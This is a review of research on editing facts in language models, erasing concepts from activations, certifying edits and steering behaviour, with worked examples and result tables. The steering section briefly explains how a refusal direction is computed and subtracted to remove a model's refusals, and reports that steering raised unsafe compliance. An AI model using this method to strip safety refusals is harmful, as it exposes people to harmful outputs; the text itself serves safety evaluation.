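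Their own experiments found that editing how a model responds to a single moral scenario can shift its moral judgements in many others. People could easily disagree about whether an edit should spread this way. A developer who edits a model to stop it covering up one theft would probably welcome the same change in similar cases, but someone who wants one character in a game to tell lies would not want the model to lie elsewhere.

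Even with an agreed list of facts to keep, the usual scores can miss a lot of change. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define locality for questions "whose knowledge needs to be preserved", so they also assume that the facts to keep have already been identified. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT. A common test checks whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer to a neighbouring question than to the newly inserted answer. The model passed 89.3% of these tests before editing and 87.7% after, but its most likely next token stayed the same for only 76.8% of the questions. On a second dataset, that token stayed the same for only 46.0% of questions, while a standard accuracy score rose from 38.6% to 43.3%. A different first token can be a harmless change of wording, so these figures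 overstate the damage, but the usual scores clearly understate how much the model has changed.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) was among the first systematic tests of an edit's consequences. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits to facts from the database Wikidata, with six kinds of test. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows MEMIT's percentage accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of facts.

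| Kind of test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 35.3 |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas | 39.1 |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother | 97.6 |
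| Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | 73.3 |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 39.1 |

The researchers counted only successful edits and questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Across four models, methods that edit parameters averaged between 38% and 66%. A much simpler method, which left the parameters alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", did better. On LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it read the fact in the prompt, but it worked out fewer when the fact was edited into its parameters.

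To write the tests, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which others, for 54 relations. An example in their paper shows how hard this is. Giving Prince a new sibling, Nicholas, should leave Prince's mother unchanged, but elsewhere in the paper a rule gives siblings the same mother. Either can be right, since Nicholas might be a half-brother. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

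Editing methods still struggle with ripple effects. An edit can fail to update facts that should change with it and also disrupt facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, on GPT-J with the same benchmark. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but its answers went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, both figures were higher than average, at 66.8% and 71.2%.

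### There is no settled standard for the consequences

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that better methods alone would not resolve the difficulty. Researchers usually want an edited model to stay logically consistent, a goal philosophers have studied for decades as belief revision. When new information contradicts what someone believes, they may have to give up several old beliefs, and there is no accepted theory of which ones.

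Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with model editing. One is that a new fact often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from a third country. The consequences of larger changes are even harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

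Another problem is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Seeing a green apple is very weak evidence that all ravens are black, but if the apple were the last unseen object in the world, it would settle the matter. Two people who disagree about how many objects remain unseen can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Researchers had judged edited models' answers without checking the models' prior beliefs.

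A typical edit request also contains a prompt and a new answer but no source or supporting evidence. The right response depends on who is asking, since a developer correcting a mistake wants the model to accept the change, while a chatbot should often doubt a stranger who asserts the same thing.

Asking experts to label the consequences of an edit doesn't fully solve the problem. If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, a model should revise its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about by how much. Averaging their answers could give a number that none of them accepts. Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. If a model is more like a database, its maintainers are responsible for keeping the entries consistent.

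To get a clear standard, they built a small world in which the right answers can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata facts and made some properties depend on others, so that where people studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates the probability of an occupation as

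P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) P(school)

with the sum over all schools. Suppose 40% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 2% of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that someone studied there from 1% to 95%, the probability that they are a politician should rise from about 2% to 38%. The researchers also specified the strength of the evidence. They counted each edit as 1,000 new observations, or as the smallest number that would make the new fact at least 95% probable.

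The edits used a light form of fine-tuning and succeeded on the edited sentence every time. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one example, the model learned that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference. It did not even accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

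The model was tiny and had barely learned what words like "and" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better. The standard also depends on the researchers' decisions that education affects occupation and that place of birth affects citizenship, and they acknowledge that someone else could choose a different Bayesian model. Given those choices, though, they can say exactly how far an edit should spread.

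### Where a fact is stored

It is natural to hope that a model's structure will help, and that finding where a fact is stored will show where to edit it. ROME and MEMIT grew out of this idea. Their inventors used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it loses the answer. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001.
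3. Copy the original activations back at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In causal tracing, a large recovery suggests that the restored layers carry the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was no better at predicting whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

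The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer could override what another contributes. They conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions. The link between tracing results and editing success may also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports their correlation across layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

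### When an edit misses the same fact

An edit can fail to cover its intended scope even when nobody disputes what that scope is. A model edited to complete "The president is" with "Silva" should also name Silva when a user asks who the president is. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that after developers edit several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, the model often completes the edited sentences correctly but gives wrong answers when users ask for the same facts through questions or instructions.

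They trace part of the failure to the key covariance, C, which is meant to protect other knowledge. In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs and C = diag(100, 1), the output for the key (1, 1) must rise by 1, and the update is about (0.01, 0.99). If a question about the same fact produces the key (1, 0.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the original, its output rises by only 0.41. Replacing C with the identity matrix changes the update to (0.5, 0.5), and the output then rises by 0.70. The protection concentrates the edit in a direction that the sample rarely uses, so a small difference between keys in that direction greatly weakens the edit, while a difference in the common direction would hardly matter.

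In Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing shifted the edit's effect by 26.1 units on average, but the model still gave the new answer only under random shifts of up to about 23.3. Using the identity matrix reduced the shift from rephrasing to 17.4. Combining this with training on varied phrasings raised success on instruction-style questions from 75.5% to 86.7%, while locality barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.3%.

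The covariance is only part of the cause. For a single isolated edit, the tolerance was 92.9, far more than the shift, so the problem arises mainly when one stored value has to work for several facts. The researchers call the covariance redundant because keys for different subjects are already almost at right angles. That claim is too strong, because their locality test covers other facts, whereas earlier experiments with different reference samples found large effects on mathematics.

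### When an edit stays in one language

An edit to a fact, such as the name of a president, should also change the answer in other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

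One cause is that the same subject produces different keys in different languages. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit makes to the layer's output, and r₂ the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would make. Under ROME, a question in Hindi receives only αr₁, where

α = k₁'C⁻¹k₂ / k₁'C⁻¹k₁

and k₁ and k₂ are the English and Hindi keys. The researchers split r₂ into a part along r₁, equal to γr₁, and a perpendicular part p. The squared error, relative to the size of r₁, is then

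(γ − α)² + ‖p‖²/‖r₁‖²

For Hindi, α averaged 0.025, γ averaged 0.231, and p was 0.901 times as long as r₁. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.04 for the first term and 0.81 for the second. Better-matched keys could remove only the first term. Most of the error occurs because the Hindi edit points in a direction that the English edit doesn't contain. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact still left p 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as r₁.

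Verma and colleagues then trained the model to bring the keys closer together. For Hindi, α rose to 0.618, but the success rate with ROME rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% for Urdu and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% for German. The error in the layer's output correlated weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse the English edit did than a native one, so it is also only a partial explanation. Still, a developer who corrects dangerous medical advice in English can't assume that the model's answers in Hindi will be corrected too.

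In each of these cases, the geometry of keys and updates determines how far an edit spreads. How far it should spread depends instead on logic (the president's spouse is whoever is married to the president), evidence (whether Costa resigned or died) and purpose (whether the developer is correcting the record or writing a novel).

### Is the spread a reasonable guess?

One could object that this separation is too strict, because nobody can list every consequence of an edit, while a model has learned from its training text which facts go together. If an edit spreads to facts that the model represents similarly, the spread may be a reasonable guess at what is related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) does attribute ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal space, and *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*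 (2024) relates them to the similarity of gradients between facts.

The new president provides a test. Suppose the model's representations of four questions had these similarities to the edited fact:

| Question | Similarity | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the president? | 0.8 | yes |
| Where was Costa born? | 0.7 | no |
| Who commands the armed forces? | 0.3 | yes |
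| At what temperature does water boil? | 0.0 | no |

Similarity is a useful guide to the first and last questions, but no cut-off gets all four right, because Costa's birthplace is more similar to the edited fact than command of the army is. Texts about a president mention both, but only command of the army passes to the new president. Similarity also can't supply the new answer. The president's spouse has to change to Silva's husband, but an edit that merely spreads to similar facts might produce Silva's own name.

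Measurements by Huang, Liu and colleagues give the reply some support. With most methods, facts that training had already tied to the edited one were more likely to update correctly. But facts that should have stayed the same went wrong more often when their keys were closer to the edit's key. Facts that should have changed did best when their keys were moderately close, and results could be worse with very close keys when the new answers differed. These are correlations across naturally occurring edits, so they don't establish the cause.

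The paper's own method uses closeness more carefully, only after listing which facts to change and which to keep. It makes these lists before editing, using logical rules and a language model. It then penalises large changes to any fact whose key lies near the key of a fact on the keep list, and discourages very different internal targets for facts with similar keys. On Llama 3, it left 72.4% of other facts about the subject intact, compared with 58.7% for the best earlier method, and scored 72.1% on logical consequences, compared with 63.1%. Without the penalty on large changes, the share of other facts left intact fell to 56.1%.

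The lists were mostly accurate. In an audit of 200 edits from RippleEdits, 95.1% of the entries to change and 96.8% of the entries to keep were correct, although 7.5% of the edits had at least one wrong or conflicting entry. But whether Costa is alive doesn't fit well on either list. If a developer leaves it off both, whether the edit changes it depends on the geometry of the model's representations.

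## Erasing a concept with the least possible change

Concept erasure removes a whole attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a model's activations on every input, whereas model editing targets one fact at a time. A company might want to erase gender before using a model to screen job applications. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the map that erases a concept with the smallest possible change to the activations. This map stays the same whatever protection weights a developer gives to different directions.

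### The theorem

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Belrose and colleagues proved that these three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, for example for men and for women.
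- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the attribute.

"Better" means a lower average loss under any convex loss, the kind people normally use to train such classifiers. A hand-picked threshold can still beat guessing. If one entry is −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 1, 1 and −2 for three women, both averages are 0, but the rule "negative means man" is right for four of the six.

Many maps satisfy these conditions, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses, among all maps of the form r(x) = Px + b, the one with the smallest average squared distance between r(x) and x. For a single numerical or yes/no attribute it is

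r(x) = x − c · cᵀV⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀV⁻¹c)

Here μ is the average activation, V is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c contains the covariance of each entry with the attribute. With several categories, the formula becomes r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ). W rescales the activations so that all directions have variance 1 and none are correlated, P now projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

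### Gender and profession

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, g, measures how strongly a CV suggests that the applicant is a man, and the second, p, measures how strongly it suggests an engineering career. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

To erase g, the developer sets c = (1, 0.6). Multiplying V by (1, 0) also gives (1, 0.6), so V⁻¹c = (1, 0), and the fraction in the formula is just g. The result is

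r(g, p) = (g, p) − g(1, 0.6) = (0, p − 0.6g)

The variance of the profession entry falls from 1 to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The developer asked only to erase gender, but the edit also removed 36% of the variance in profession.

### Why the weights drop out

Giving profession a larger weight does not protect it from the erasure. Suppose a developer minimises α₁ times the squared change in the first entry plus α₂ times the squared change in the second, with a large α₂. After erasure, each entry must be uncorrelated with g, and the only combinations of g and p that qualify are multiples of p − 0.6g. The multiple closest to g is zero, and the multiple closest to p is p − 0.6g itself. Each entry can be chosen separately, so α₁ and α₂ only scale the two minimisation problems and don't change their solutions.

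The same argument works for any fixed way of measuring squared distance, because one can always choose perpendicular axes along which the cost is a weighted sum of squares. It is similar to the cancellation in exact fact editing, where the importance of a layer's outputs dropped out. It depends on these assumptions:

1. Erasure is complete. If the developer merely penalised the squared covariance with g, with a penalty strength of 1, the second entry would become p − 0.3g for α₂ = 1 and p − 0.1g for α₂ = 5.
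2. The map can be any affine map, so it can set each output entry independently. If P had to be symmetric, as in the orthogonal projections of earlier methods, the second entry would be 0.74(p − 0.6g) with equal weights and 0.996(p − 0.6g) with a hundred times more weight on profession.
3. The cost is an average of squared changes, with the same weights for every input.
4. Every weight is positive. A direction with zero weight can change in any way that keeps the attribute erased. The map is also arbitrary along directions in which the activations never vary.

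Under these assumptions, a developer gets the same map whether or not they care about preserving profession. They can influence the result only by choosing which attribute to erase and which sample to use. In a sample where gender and profession had a correlation of 0.2, erasing gender would leave 96% of the variance in profession.

### Damage or purpose

If a bank's model lends more to engineers only because it associates them with men, the missing 36% is what the bank wanted to remove, but the same loss would harm a recruitment service that needs to match engineers with engineering jobs. The theorem applies identically to both cases because V and c are the same.

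*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a case where the correlated part was unwanted. Document embeddings often cluster by source or language, which makes it harder to compare documents by topic. Erasing source or language with LEACE merged the clusters and never reduced performance at finding pairs of translated texts.

Belrose and colleagues tested a more contested case, erasing gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

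A developer who regards the loss as damage can add the condition that erasure leave the activations' covariance with a named task exactly unchanged. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE, which erases one attribute under this condition. The table applies three methods to the example, with profession as the task for SPLICE.

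| Method | First entry | Second entry | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0 | p − 0.6g | 1.36 |
| Orthogonal projection | −0.44(p − 0.6g) | 0.74(p − 0.6g) | 1.53 |
| SPLICE | 0.94(p − 0.6g) | 1.56(p − 0.6g) | 2.13 |

SPLICE amplifies what is left of profession but cannot restore what erasure removed. In all three rows the second entry has a correlation of 0.8 with the original p. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any of these maps. The choice of map matters when later parts of the model stay fixed and depend on a signal of a certain size, as in most language models.

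They tested this on Llama models with sentences about people's work, aiming to remove stereotypes (a plumber is probably "he") and keep facts (a waitress is "she"). The table gives the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

| Model and method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
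| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE on both models, though it exaggerated the signal on one and lost part of it on the other. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving this covariance helps. They also say the method could preserve almost any other direction instead, so someone still has to specify the task.

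### Erased overall, visible within a group

Anyone who knows an applicant's profession, which is rarely secret, can also recover their gender in this example. Subtracting the erased entry, p − 0.6g, from p leaves 0.6g. The activations contain no linear information about gender across all applicants, but they fully determine it among applicants with the same profession.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general for yes/no attributes. If the attribute and the task are associated, and the activations still carry a linear signal about the task after erasure, they must also carry a linear signal about the attribute within at least one task group. The result applies to SPLICE because it is designed to keep the task signal.

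The researchers tested this on embeddings of chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting collapsed lungs. The embeddings should not reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, which is part of their treatment history. About 88% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. Each score is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

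| Test | Original | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE damaged linear diagnosis far more than the variant did and protected treatment history no better within diagnosis groups. But the variant, by design, leaves in whatever the diagnosis implies about treatment, so it suits a hospital that has already agreed to share diagnoses and would be wrong for one that wants to hide any sign that a patient had a tube. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the variant's advantage was not statistically significant overall.

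### What "least change" does not measure

In the face photographs, LEACE also leaves information about gender that non-linear methods can use. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. If an entry is 0 for every woman and −1 or 1 equally often for men, its average is the same for both groups and LEACE leaves it unchanged, but squaring it reveals everyone's gender.

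The more completely a method erases a concept, the less information it can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much any method can keep when it removes all information about the concept. With eight equally likely representations, four for each gender, the original carries three bits of information, and perfect erasure can keep at most two. This measure also has default weights, since it counts a bit about profession the same as a bit about punctuation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in practice, where concepts became harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions.

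The result on new photographs is slightly above 0.5 because the researchers estimated the averages from a finite sample. Changing the dataset can have a larger effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a plain projection, not LEACE, to remove language-related directions estimated on one set of mathematics problems. On a second set, a new linear classifier could still identify the language.

Effects on later layers are harder to predict. For a small edit, the change in a model's outputs is roughly a weighted squared distance that gives more weight to directions the outputs are more sensitive to. LEACE would minimise this change whatever the weights were, as long as they were the same on every input. But in a deep network they vary from input to input, which violates the third assumption.

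*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of how spread out a galaxy looks from a model that analyses galaxies, after the first of its twelve blocks. Before the erasure, a linear predictor explained 90% of the measure's variance at that point, and afterwards it explained none. One attention step later it explained 91%, almost the same as in the untouched model. The erasure was guaranteed for the average over all of a galaxy's tokens, and the individual tokens evidently still held enough information to rebuild the measure. The side effect on redshift (an indicator of distance) lasted to the end of the model, where a linear predictor explained 86.5% of the variance in redshift, compared with 91.8% without the erasure and 90.8% after a control erasure with shuffled labels.

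To stop a concept from returning, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer in turn. Each erasure makes the smallest possible change to the activations, but together the changes badly damaged the models when the concept was part of speech, such as noun or verb. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. The loss of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by guessing tokens from their overall frequency. Erasing random directions had little effect, so the models depend on part-of-speech information.

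Two features can also share a direction without being correlated. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks that represent 16 independent features in four dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing B with LEACE raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. If the two directions overlap only partly, a linear map can remove B and keep A, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1.25 at a cosine similarity of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99. Training only the output for B to stay inactive left A unharmed, but restoring a single number brought back much of the network's ability to detect B.

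Even successful erasure does not show how a model will behave. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that LEACE made a target harder to recover with new linear classifiers, but cautions that this does not show the meaning is gone. Its experiments did not include generating text after erasure.

### Proofs about named skills

LEACE limits the total change without protecting anything in particular. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) instead name one skill to remove and another to preserve, and prove that an edit does both for every input in a stated region.

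Each skill has its own output, which is positive when the skill fires. Skill A counts as removed if its output is never above zero in the region, and skill B counts as preserved if its output keeps the correct sign there. A solver searches for an input that breaks either claim. If it proves that none exists, both claims hold throughout the region, including at points nobody tested.

Uddin and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure that only queries a model a finite number of times can certify that a skill has been removed. One edit they constructed passed tests at 40,401 evenly spaced points, but the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide between them. Ordinary training produced three similar failures among 160 models with four or five inputs.

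The models are tiny, and the exact solver handles simple networks with two to five inputs and transformers eight numbers wide. For a standard two-layer transformer, 64 numbers wide, the researchers used a method that sometimes fails to prove a true claim but never proves a false one. It certified removal for disturbances of up to 0.0091 in the token embeddings, and preservation for disturbances of up to 0.0079. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding at least 324 times as far, so these last proofs provide little evidence about the effects of rewording a prompt.

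Their account of steering is exact for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the edit adds s·v to the hidden units, where s is the dose. The output for skill B on input x then shifts by

s · κ(x), where κ(x) = Σ_j u_j v_j

The sum runs over the hidden units that are active on x, and u_j is the weight from unit j to B's output. If these weights are zero for all the steered units, steering never affects B. Otherwise the shift in B's output grows in proportion to the dose until some steered unit switches on or off. If B's output is 0.6 and κ is −0.05, a dose of 4 lowers the output to 0.4, and B fails at a dose of 12 if no unit has switched by then. Because κ depends on which units are active, the same dose can break B on some inputs but not others.

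In one small network, steering reduced the disturbance that B could provably withstand from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4, and to 0.0656 at 16. Switching off the units responsible for A left it at 0.0996. In the eight-wide transformer, no steering dose removed A while preserving B. Switching off A's circuit did both, but B's margin fell from 0.034 to 0.013, so precise edits can have side effects too.

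A certificate makes the developer's priorities explicit, but it requires an exact definition of each skill. Uddin and colleagues use skills such as checking whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. They acknowledge that no comparable rule exists for harmful advice. Any skill missing from the list is unprotected.

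## Steering one behaviour and protecting the others

Developers who steer a language model usually check only whether its answers change as intended, and seldom prove anything about the result. Side effects can appear in behaviours that seem unrelated to the change. For example, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, towards shorter answers. Its rate of unsafe compliance (harmful answers to harmful requests) rose from 24.5% to 32.5% in tests that mostly tried to get round its refusals.

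### From contrasting prompts to a vector

A common way to build a steering vector uses multiple-choice questions, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Each question p has one answer that expresses the behaviour, y⁺, and an opposite answer, y⁻. The developer runs the model on the question followed by the letter of the first answer and records the activation h at that letter, then repeats this with the other letter. Over n questions, the steering vector is

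v = (1/n) Σ_i [h(p_i, y_i⁺) − h(p_i, y_i⁻)]

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the letter, so whatever they share cancels out. The developer steers by adding αv, where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

The average can hide a lot of variation between pairs. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the vector is (2, 0). Differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4) give the same vector, although it describes them much less well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this fit by the average cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, which is 0.89 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A high value means that one direction represents the pairs well, but it doesn't show that the direction contains only the intended behaviour, because the average also includes anything else that consistently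 differs between the two sides.

Other methods change one of the two stages. Some use the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, which may have little to do with the behaviour. Others subtract each activation's component along a direction instead of adding the direction. Researchers often remove refusals this way. They compute the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

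### Testing many behaviours at once

To find out what else steering changes, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, assembled 18 existing datasets into a benchmark, which they presented at the ICML conference. It covers nine areas of behaviour, which they call perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias and implicit bias
- hallucination that contradicts a supplied text, and hallucination that no source supports
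- social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes resisting common misconceptions
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

The researchers applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, they aimed to remove refusals or to reduce one kind of hallucination or bias, and then measured the other perspectives.

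Social behaviours deteriorated most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals often worsened everyday moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. For example, steering against contradictions of a supplied text moved Gemma left and Llama right, each relative to its own starting point.

The average effects were much smaller than these extremes. The table shows the typical size of the change, in percentage points, for four perspectives, excluding political views.

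| Aim of steering | Social behaviours | Normative judgement | Epistemic integrity | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

A safety team would not want to deploy the intervention in the first row. Siu and colleagues included it because researchers mostly use these methods to remove refusals, and because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything. The other two rows are a better guide to well-meant steering. In all three cases, a developer who tested only reasoning would have concluded that steering was nearly harmless.

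The names of the behaviours were a poor guide to which ones would change together. In a further experiment, the researchers steered Llama towards better moral judgement. Two of the methods succeeded and also reduced contradictions of supplied texts, but they increased both kinds of bias. Side effects also differed between two methods for steering Llama away from unsupported claims. One reduced contradictions of supplied texts and the other increased them.

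The evidence is weakest for the most striking results. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, and the language model that judges the replies agrees only moderately well with people. Siu and colleagues advise reading those scores as trends. On the political questions, Llama gave neither permitted answer about two thirds of the time, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The models also had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens.

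### One score for all side effects

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a score that they call entanglement. If y_j is the model's score on dataset j before steering and y_j′ its score afterwards, then over n datasets outside the target

Entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ_j (y_j′ − y_j)²]

This is the root mean square of the changes. With four datasets, a drop of 0.20 on one and no change on the others gives √(0.04/4) = 0.10. A drop of 0.10 on all four also gives 0.10, and so does a gain of 0.10 on all four. A developer might accept four small losses but not a large one, and would welcome four gains, yet all three cases get the same score. Despite its name, the score measures changes in behaviour, so it can't show whether two behaviours share directions inside the model.

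The formula also gives every dataset equal weight by default. When the researchers remove refusals, the four social behaviours account for four of the sixteen datasets in the average, and explicit bias for one. These proportions reflect how earlier researchers divided up their tests.

The researchers deliberately report side effects as raw changes, so that readers can judge them for themselves. They do normalise gains on the target, dividing each gain by the room left for improvement. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 50%, the same as one from 0.20 to 0.60. If they treated side effects this way, a one-point change on a dataset where the model already scores 99% would count as much as a 100-point change on a dataset where it scores zero.

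This is a good reason not to divide by the remaining room, but raw changes can understate an increase in failures. If a model's safety score falls from 99.9% to 99%, it loses only 0.9 percentage points, but failures become ten times as common. Whether that matters more than losing five points on a test of flattery depends on how the developer values the two behaviours.

Siu and colleagues also divide success by entanglement, which hides more information. A ratio of 8 could come from a gain of 4% with side effects of half a point, or from a gain of 64% with side effects of eight points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best method for reducing bias had a ratio of 8.4 and the best for removing refusals had 9.7, but steering against bias never closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the method for removing refusals closed over half.

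The paper reports the change on each dataset for every model and method, with tests of statistical significance, so a developer can replace the default weights. An appendix splits the squared score into harmful and beneficial parts. Harmful changes account for 84.3% of the total, so in most cases the score does indicate damage. But removing refusals changed epistemic integrity by 6.6 points, and only 30% of the squared change was harmful. A developer using the combined score would have counted this mostly beneficial change among the larger side effects.

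To make this split, the researchers had to say which direction was better on each dataset. They left out political views, presumably because neither direction counts as an improvement. A party's campaign office and a public broadcaster, for example, would disagree about how to score a shift to the left.

### The filter on ordinary instructions

Before measuring any side effects, Siu and colleagues choose vectors by trying different layers and strengths. They discard any combination that changes the model's next-token probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1 on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. From the rest, they choose the one that works best on the target behaviour.

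The researchers describe the filter as a way to keep the interventions realistic, but it also decides what to protect, although they don't present it that way. The Alpaca instructions serve as a reference sample, and the limit puts preserving the model's behaviour on them ahead of steering the target behaviour. On Gemma, every candidate direction for removing refusals with one method exceeded the limit, so the researchers reported no standard result for that method. None of the 18 datasets used for the score contains the Alpaca instructions.

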